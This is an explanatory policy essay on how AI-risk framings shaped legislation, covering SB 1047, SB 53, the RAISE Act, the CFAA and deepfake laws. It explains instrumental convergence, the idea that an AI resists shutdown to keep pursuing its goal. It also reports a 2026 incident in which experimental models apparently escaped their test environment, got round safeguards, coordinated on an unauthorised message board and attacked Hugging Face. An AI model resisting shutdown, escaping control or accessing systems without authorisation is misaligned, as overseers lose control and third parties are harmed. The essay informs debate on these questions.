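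In this argument, an AI could resist being switched off without hating anyone. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to keep a warehouse stocked. The system can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It would have the same reason if its job were to trade shares or design bridges. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with quite different goals converge on the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

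Researchers dispute nearly every step of the argument, including whether AI will become that powerful, whether training will leave it with goals that conflict with ours, and whether developers would notice in time. The argument is a forecast that nobody has shown to be true or false. The film picture of armed robots that hate humanity is clearly misleading, and the people who make the argument reject it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, complained in 2018 about journalists who put the Terminator on every article. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that such stories had damaged work on AI risk by making it sound ridiculous.

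skluug thinks they protest too much. In the first Terminator film, Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. That is instrumental convergence, more or less. skluug suspects that experts disown the film mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. That may be so, and skluug is right about the plot. But a newspaper reader sees a metal skeleton with red eyes and no dialogue, and the skeleton suggests that the danger is malice in a robot body.

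Films can help policy when they get the cause of a danger right. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out at about the time that efforts to track asteroids won political support. Both films are silly in places, but the danger in each is a large object on course to hit the Earth, and using telescopes to track such objects is a sensible response.

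### Two letters and a run of summits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk, warned of propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control of civilisation. No major lab paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

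In Entman's terms, that sentence is only half a frame, because it defines a problem and says that the problem matters but gives no cause and no particular remedy. This let people who disagreed about how AI might kill everyone all sign it, which was presumably the intention. It also left readers to supply the cause themselves, and they could take one from the films.

Governments responded quickly, though ChatGPT had already got their attention. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By February 2025, when France hosted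 the summit, its name no longer included "safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The British institute still tests new models, and Downs would have predicted that an agency founded during a burst of alarm would outlast it.

### SB 1047 and the harms it named

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

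The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines "critical harm" without mentioning extinction. The definition covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The third clause, which comes closest to the fear of losing control of AI, applies when a model acts with limited human oversight and does harm on the same scale through conduct that would be a serious crime "if committed by a human". The fourth covers other grave harms of comparable severity.

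Many crimes require intent, and nobody knows whether a machine can intend anything. That problem defeated some sponsors of personhood bills. In the third clause, the drafters avoided it by asking only whether a person who did the same thing would be guilty.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The developer would then have had to test the model before release, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training,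 and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

So the bill's text was much narrower than the warnings of 2023. An accident can cause $500 million in damage without threatening the species, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still want rules against such accidents. But the alarming framing did influence which AI systems the bill covered. The bill did not cover deepfakes or small models that wrongly reject loan applications. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained to Wiener that the bill focused heavily on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI had already caused.

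Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, opposed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and passed the amended version 30 to 9 in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Would it have sent developers to jail?

The best-known false claim in the campaign over the bill came from its opponents. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

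The claim started from an earlier draft of the bill, which required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it could reasonably have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, said that was impossible to account for. His complaint was fair, because people shouldn't have to swear to things they can't know.

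Perjury means lying on purpose. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reached the same conclusion from California law, under which perjury requires the speaker to know the statement is false. No version of the bill would have sent a developer to jail for honestly missing a danger. In the final version, a senior officer signs a compliance statement that does not mention perjury, and the attorney general can bring only a civil action. Opposition continued after legislators dropped the perjury clause, so fear of prison was probably never the main reason for it.

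Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, was more careful. It said the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability" on developers. This was literally true because the draft still contained the perjury clause. But it was misleading, because a startup founder was unlikely to guess that criminal liability applied only to people who lied to the state and had spent enough to be covered by the bill.

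The firm was less careful about the standard developers had to meet. Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazards listed in the bill. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty. Legislators later weakened the requirement to "reasonable care". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* makes a similar claim, that developers would have to guarantee against misuse.

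*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, gives a more detailed example. A hacker who writes poor English asks a model for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a plant. The group suggests that the developer might face a perjury investigation, and compares this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The bill's final text deals with this case fairly well. It covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or gives "precise instructions" for one, and a model that only writes the email does neither. It also excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

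The argument over open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, was more evenly balanced. Critics said a "kill switch" would amount to a ban, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener called the phrase evocative but misleading, and the bill's text supports him, because the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled. But developers would also have had to take reasonable care that altered versions of their models didn't cause critical harm. A cautious company might have decided not to release a model at all, which was a legitimate concern even though it would not be a ban.

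Wiener's own account wasn't entirely accurate. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill that passed eight weeks later allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe. He also said that startups weren't covered, but the final text applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power adapting a covered model, which some startups can afford to do. These errors were smaller than the claim about jail, but they made the bill sound milder than it was, and a founder who relied on them would have underestimated the risk.

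There is little sign that the false claims led to the veto of SB 1047. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and not by the risk of how people used them, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. On that view, a small model that helps run a hospital may need more supervision than a huge one that writes advertisements. This is a serious objection, and it does not depend on the false claims about prison. Those claims may still have helped the bill's opponents by persuading startup founders to contact legislators. But the opponents had enough accurate arguments that the veto could easily have happened without the false ones.

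### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group co-led by Li. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which his office described as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

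| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion | Close to SB 53 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Close to SB 53 |
| Main duties | Test, audit, be able to shut down, withhold unreasonably risky models | Publish a safety framework and test results, report incidents | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
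| Result | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 addresses the same kinds of harm as SB 1047: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It adds a model evading the control of its developer or user, a harm taken directly from the argument about losing control. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, had a stronger rule that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it.

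None of these texts depends on the claim that AI might kill everyone. A harm to 50 people is on the scale of a bad industrial accident, and the two laws that passed mainly require companies to publish information, which costs a large company little. The laws will still be useful if the extinction argument is wrong, and legislators can amend them. They do quite well by the test of soundness used so far, although requiring companies to disclose a risk does not by itself reduce it.

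The warnings probably helped here. Wiener outlined his first bill in September 2023, four months after the extinction statement, and both his bills built on promises that companies made while the warnings were still recent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called SB 53 a win for pragmatic perspectives, according to All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*. The legislative process took more than two years and included a veto, but it turned an alarming sentence that proposed no remedy into a modest law with several.

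### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the warnings were a way to avoid regulation. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns against harmful uses of automated decisions. In his account, tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. He says AI executives found a better method, which was to draw attention to enormous future dangers. This made discrimination and deepfakes look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control their inventions.

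Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. The executives who called for a pause didn't pause, and the European Union was then negotiating the AI Act, which threatened their profits. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He concedes that the executives more likely noticed a useful story than planned one in a secret meeting.

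Some of this argument is weaker than it looks. A non-profit group wrote the pause letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it. Kayser-Bril also writes that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned human extinction, though only to say that such long-term worries should have little influence on policy at the time. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for the most capable models.

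The usual reply is that AI companies lobbied against binding rules on the danger they described. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. In 2025, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly.

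This reply works against the charge that large companies talk about extinction because they want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford, since companies with that plan would have welcomed SB 1047. It doesn't work against Kayser-Bril's version of the charge, in which the companies want no binding rules at all. He would predict that a company would warn of extinction, offer voluntary promises and then fight the bill.

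Hinton and Bengio are better evidence against him, because they had no AI company to protect but gave the same warning and then supported the bill. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign in their experiments that such warnings distract the public from present harms. The warnings can also hurt the companies. Technology shares fell when Amodei and others called for slower development in September 2026. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A prospectus is an unusual place for a marketing trick, although lawyers list even remote risks there to prevent lawsuits.

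Many executives probably believe the warnings, and their companies have probably found them useful too. Neither the belief nor the usefulness shows whether the warnings are true. A company's motives matter more when it proposes a remedy. If it proposes to supervise itself, legislators have good reason to ask for something stronger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the debate got an event of the kind Birkland studied, when OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the agents had got round safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

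This showed that AI agents can act together against the wishes of the people who run them, which critics had often dismissed as science fiction. It was reasonable to say in 2018 that this was far off, but it is wrong to say so now. The incident doesn't prove the argument about extinction, since nobody died and breaking into a company is far easier than defeating humanity.

Members of Congress reacted within weeks. By 23 July a bipartisan group had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Stan (2026) in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The bill would require the leading companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Its name uses the phrase that Wiener had called misleading two years earlier. On 3 September two more House members, one from each party, announced a bill on security standards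 for AI agents, according to Sabin (2026) in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. Senators from both parties also sent questions to OpenAI, according to ABC News (2026) in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for what their systems break (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit but accepted that the breach was serious. If the suit succeeds, the first binding response to a runaway AI will come from an ordinary anti-hacking law.

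California's new law, SB 53, fits the attack rather badly. Most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death or injury, so a company would have to decide whether its agents had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 had a broader category, for incidents in which a model acts "other than at the request of a user" and demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm. The vetoed bill described the events of 2026 more closely than the one that passed, which is some evidence of its drafters' foresight but doesn't show that the bill would have prevented the attack.

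### From "hoax" to accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). People will be able to check that forecast by September 2027. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave similar warnings.

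President Trump responded two days later with a series of posts in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and listed beliefs he dismissed as hoaxes, including that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Amodei had written about software and hacking. Trump responded with the film image of marching robots, which Yudkowsky and Piper had been rejecting for years. Defenders of autonomous weapons had used the same tactic in Geneva. Trump was right that no robots were about to march into American cities. But anyone who relied on his post to understand the debate would have concluded that the warnings were baseless, even though Hugging Face had been attacked two months earlier. By the standard applied to campaigners, this reassuring framing was misleading.

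Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He and Kayser-Bril both suspect the executives' motives, but Trump accuses them of inviting regulation, while Kayser-Bril accuses them of escaping it.

On 29 September, 15 days after the posts, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the accord is a single page that sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

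The accord is less of a reversal than it seems, because Trump opposed binding rules before and after it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The White House did come to accept, within two weeks, that there was something to audit.

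On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on the first dates for the accord, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor without ever publishing a finding.

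Under SB 1047, any of these companies with a covered model would have had to hire an auditor during 2026, publish a redacted report and give the attorney general the unredacted version on request. Wiener had argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments can shift when a company's leadership changes or competition gets harder. The accord is the second set of voluntary commitments made at the White House in just over three years. The administration's 2026 policy framework would also override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress enacted the framework and it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the companies could be bound by little more than their own promises.

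### Incidents and imagery

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have influenced federal policy more than any picture of a robot did. Congress had bills on runaway AI within weeks, and the wording of the companies' commitments is even better evidence than the timing. They agreed to controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That kind of access is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did in July, and no one would derive it from a Terminator film.

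Trump faced other pressures when he signed the accord. Congressional elections were five weeks away, data centres had become unpopular, and the heads of the leading companies were asking for some kind of oversight, so he might have wanted a signing ceremony anyway.

The 2023 warnings also achieved more without an incident than this comparison suggests. The White House got its first voluntary commitments four months after the pause letter and the accord about two months after the attack. The attack led to a result sooner, but both results were sets of promises. The binding laws in California and New York came from the warnings, since both governors had signed them before the attack. Congress has passed nothing comparable since July, although five months is a short time for a federal law.

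The effects of the warnings and the attack are hard to separate. If nobody had spent years arguing that AI might slip out of control, officials might have treated the July attack as an ordinary data breach and told OpenAI to fix its network. Without the attack, Amodei's essay would have been another forecast from someone with a financial interest in AI. External audits, the most concrete promise in the accord, had appeared in Wiener's bill two years earlier, so the attack opened a policy window for a remedy that people had drafted while the danger was still hypothetical.

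## How misleading framings persist in statutes or are struck out by courts

After the attack on Hugging Face, some people asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Congress passed the first version of that law in 1984, the year after a film about a teenage hacker alarmed President Reagan. Prosecutors and companies then used its vague wording against people who had little in common with the film's hacker, and the Supreme Court didn't narrow it until 2021. In 2024 California passed two laws in response to another vivid fear, that AI deepfakes would decide elections. A federal judge struck down both within a year.

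### A film at Camp David

In "WarGames", which opened on 3 June 1983, a high school student dials into the computer of the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He thinks it is a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David the next day, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. At a White House meeting on 8 June, he put down his notes and retold the plot while the defence experts in the room tried not to smirk, according to MEL Magazine. He asked whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later he was told that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*.

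These accounts all draw on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, so the scene is less well attested than the number of retellings suggests. Kaplan (2016) also reports that the answer was prepared by Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former analyst there. Latham then became the main author of the resulting directive, NSDD-145, which put the NSA in charge of securing government, business and personal computers. People inside the agency had been warning of the danger for some time, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, and the president's question gave them an opening.

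Congress soon overrode the directive with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which left the NSA in control of military computers only. The NSA's job was to intercept foreign communications, and the law barred it from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat in the House, had objected to giving such an agency power over private computers through a classified directive.

### The bills that came before the film

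A 1983 congressional hearing on computer security opened with a clip from *WarGames* in which the hero breaks into his school's computer, according to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. Throwbacks, a nostalgia site, quotes members of Congress calling the film "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer".

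Lawmakers were working on computer crime before "WarGames" came out, so the dates don't support the suggestion in *Now I Know* that they more or less based the law on the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and Florida passed its own law in 1978. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a later federal bill in September 1982, eight months before the film was first shown.

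Congress also had a real case to consider. In 1983 a group of young hackers who called themselves the 414s broke into the computers of a New York cancer hospital. The Senate Judiciary Committee used the break-in to explain why the law was needed, writing in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) that the hackers could have changed patients' radiation doses. So the film probably sped up a law that was already on its way. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *Computer Crime* (1986) that media excitement about hackers explained some of the motivation to finally act.

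### What the film got right and wrong

"WarGames" portrayed weak computer security accurately. Its teenage hero gets into his school's computer by reading the password off a list in the office, and real systems were not much better. Dan Glickman, who chaired the 1983 hearings, complained that some computer owners had failed to take "the electronic equivalent of locking the door" (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy*, 1984). The Office of Technology Assessment found that many break-ins had done little damage or could have been prevented by simple safeguards, such as better passwords or modems that call the user back.

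The film was wrong about who posed the greatest danger. Nearly all experts agreed that outsiders did far less harm than employees authorised to use the system, such as a payroll clerk who adds a fake employee and collects the salary. The Office of Technology Assessment said there was "no question" that people had exaggerated the significance of teenage hackers. The House committee also complained that the media kept focusing on hackers when authorised staff were the greatest threat.

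Nobody had good figures for either group. The American Bar Association approached about 1,000 organisations for a survey, and more than half of the 283 that replied had been victims of some computer crime. But victims may have been more likely to reply.

This was partly a mistake about what caused the problem. Someone who pictures a boy at a keyboard will want to punish intruders, which does little about a dishonest clerk or a password on a list. The official reports recommended training and better security as well as penalties, so Congress had the more accurate account available when it wrote the law.

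### How trespass became the crime

Ribicoff's bill had mostly defined computer crime by what the offender did, such as entering false records, destroying data or stealing money. William Hughes, the New Jersey Democrat who led the work on the 1984 Act, modelled the crime on trespass, defining it as accessing certain information without authorisation. This definition works very well for break-ins by strangers but badly for employees, because they already have some access and someone has to decide exactly how far their permission goes.

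The 1984 Act protected only classified information, financial records and government computers. Negotiators removed two clauses that would have covered private computers in interstate commerce. In 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected calls for "as sweeping a Federal statute as possible". It required access to be intentional, to spare people who "stumble into" someone else's file. It also protected government workers who strayed into the wrong files in their own department, partly out of concern for whistleblowers.

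But other sections of the 1986 Act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access", and the Act never defined "authorization". The Office of Technology Assessment had listed that term among the definitions Congress could clarify.

The vague wording mattered more as Congress extended the Act to more computers. In 1994 it gave victims the right to sue (Congressional Research Service, 2005). In 1996 it passed amendments that the Senate Judiciary Committee presented as closing gaps, and the Act came to cover practically every computer connected to the internet. A phrase written for bank records and government machines now applied to office computers and shopping sites. The film had very little to do with this expansion. Legislators in 1996 were extending an existing law, which is easier than passing a new one.

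### The prosecutions and the correction

Suppose a nurse who may open any patient's record for her work looks up a neighbour out of curiosity. She has broken the hospital's rules, and the hospital could dismiss her. Whether she has also committed a federal crime depends on whether "authorized access" means access to any file her login opens or only access for purposes her employer approves.

Some prosecutors took the wider view. In 2008 they charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a fake MySpace profile to torment a 13-year-old girl, who then killed herself. Drew was cruel, but the charge rested on her breaking the website's terms of service, a theory that would have made criminals of millions of people who lie about themselves online. A judge threw out her conviction in 2009.

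In 2011 prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, with downloading millions of academic articles through MIT's network. He faced decades in prison if convicted on every count, although prosecutors had offered a plea deal of about six months. He killed himself in January 2013, before trial. Zoe Lofgren, the congresswoman who later opposed SB 1047, and Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill to stop prosecutors from treating a breach of terms of service as hacking, but Congress never passed it.

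The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021, 38 years after "WarGames" opened. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Court ruled by 6 to 3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his login allowed him to see the records. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorised access only if they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their motives. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalise sending personal emails from work. It also noted that in 1986 Congress had removed the 1984 Act's reference to the purposes of access.

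The curious nurse has not broken this law, though she may have broken others. She would break it if she borrowed a colleague's password to read the payroll.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who look for security flaws in good faith. It also said that using a false name on a social network or checking sports scores at work was not enough for a charge. The change was sensible, but a later attorney general can reverse it, and it doesn't bind private companies that sue.

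Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, arguing that the agent was entering its site without authorisation. Perplexity called this an "alarming expansion" of the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). A district court sided with Amazon, but on 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that has long criticised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), called this a rare commonsense reading of the law.

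The appeals court described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", without needing a special law on AI personhood. But the Act may now be too narrow to cover a runaway AI agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It punishes people who intentionally break in, and no human at OpenAI seems to have decided to do that. Most lawyers therefore think charges are unlikely, according to Techdirt's *9th circuit*, a page of articles about the court. The "if committed by a human" wording in SB 1047 avoided this problem.

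### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. That month, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation the most serious global risk for the next two years. Many commentators expected fakes to swing elections.

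Studies of that year's elections found much less harm from AI than people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI that Wired had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election.

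The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that deepfakes flooded the 2024 elections, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. Lists of fakes include only those that somebody noticed, Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and the Turing researchers warned that there was little data on how voters had responded.

More than two dozen states now have a law on election deepfakes. Some ban them, and others require a label. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there is no federal rule and no consensus among the states.

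### Two California laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

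AB 2839 let any recipient of "materially deceptive" election content sue over it, even if it was a repost. The term meant digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The law covered such media if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satirists were exempt if they added a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers said the required text was too big to fit on his videos.

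Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. He struck it down entirely in August 2025. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and that it let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". He also said that forcing a label onto satire would "kill the joke", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

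Mendez found that deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but that the state had failed to show that nothing less restrictive would work. He suggested that it could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only candidates who had suffered harm bring a case. A ban on false voting information would probably have covered the New Hampshire call. Even without one, the Federal Communications Commission was able to fine the consultant behind the call $6 million under existing rules on faked caller ID.

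The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes that users reported. Goldman (2024), a law professor's commentary, had predicted that it would fail for the same free speech reasons and because of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. On 5 August 2025, Mendez struck it down for the second reason, ruling that Section 230 overrode the whole law (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed that September, and the case appears to be undecided.

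Other states have also lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law against "materially deceptive media", according to The Washington Times (2026). In Montana, a former state senator, Dan Bartel, sent mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags. The state's election regulator conceded in August that the mailers were satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). A judge ruled for Bartel's committee the next month, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

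### The midterms of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. By 4 September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) put the count at 220 by mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total spent on promoting such advertisements at $187 million after the election, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, and reported that 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

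That ratio implies a total of about $60,000 for all of 2024, which is so low that it may partly reflect how few people were looking. The 2026 figure is also an undercount, because the researchers rely on news reports, disclaimers and what they spot themselves. Even so, the increase is far too large to be just a result of how the counting was done.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others made an opponent appear to say things they never said. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on the patchwork of state laws.

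People who predicted in 2023 that AI fakes would soon be common in American campaigns were right, but one election too early. There is still no good evidence that fakes decide elections. It is too soon for proper studies of November's vote, and spending doesn't measure persuasion. AI advertisements made up less than 2 percent of the roughly $10.8 billion in political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the cycle. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a growing body of evidence that these advertisements may even hurt the side that pays for them.

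The fear of deepfakes also rested on wrong assumptions about who would make them and when. Many people imagined an anonymous forger, perhaps a foreign one, releasing a fake too late for anyone to correct it. Legislators therefore wrote laws that apply only shortly before an election. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days, and Montana's law covers the last 60, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). But PolitiFact reported that political groups in Texas were openly running AI advertisements in June, five months before the vote. Requiring anyone who buys political advertising to disclose AI use would suit such cases better. Courts have long accepted notices saying who paid for an advertisement, though they might be less willing to accept a notice that spoils a joke.

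### Why some errors last longer

| Measure | Adopted | Who corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA control of civilian computers | 1984 | Congress | About 3 years |
| Ban on "exceeding authorized access" | 1986 | Supreme Court | 35 years |
| AB 2839 | September 2024 | Federal judge | 15 days to block most of it, 11 months to strike it down |
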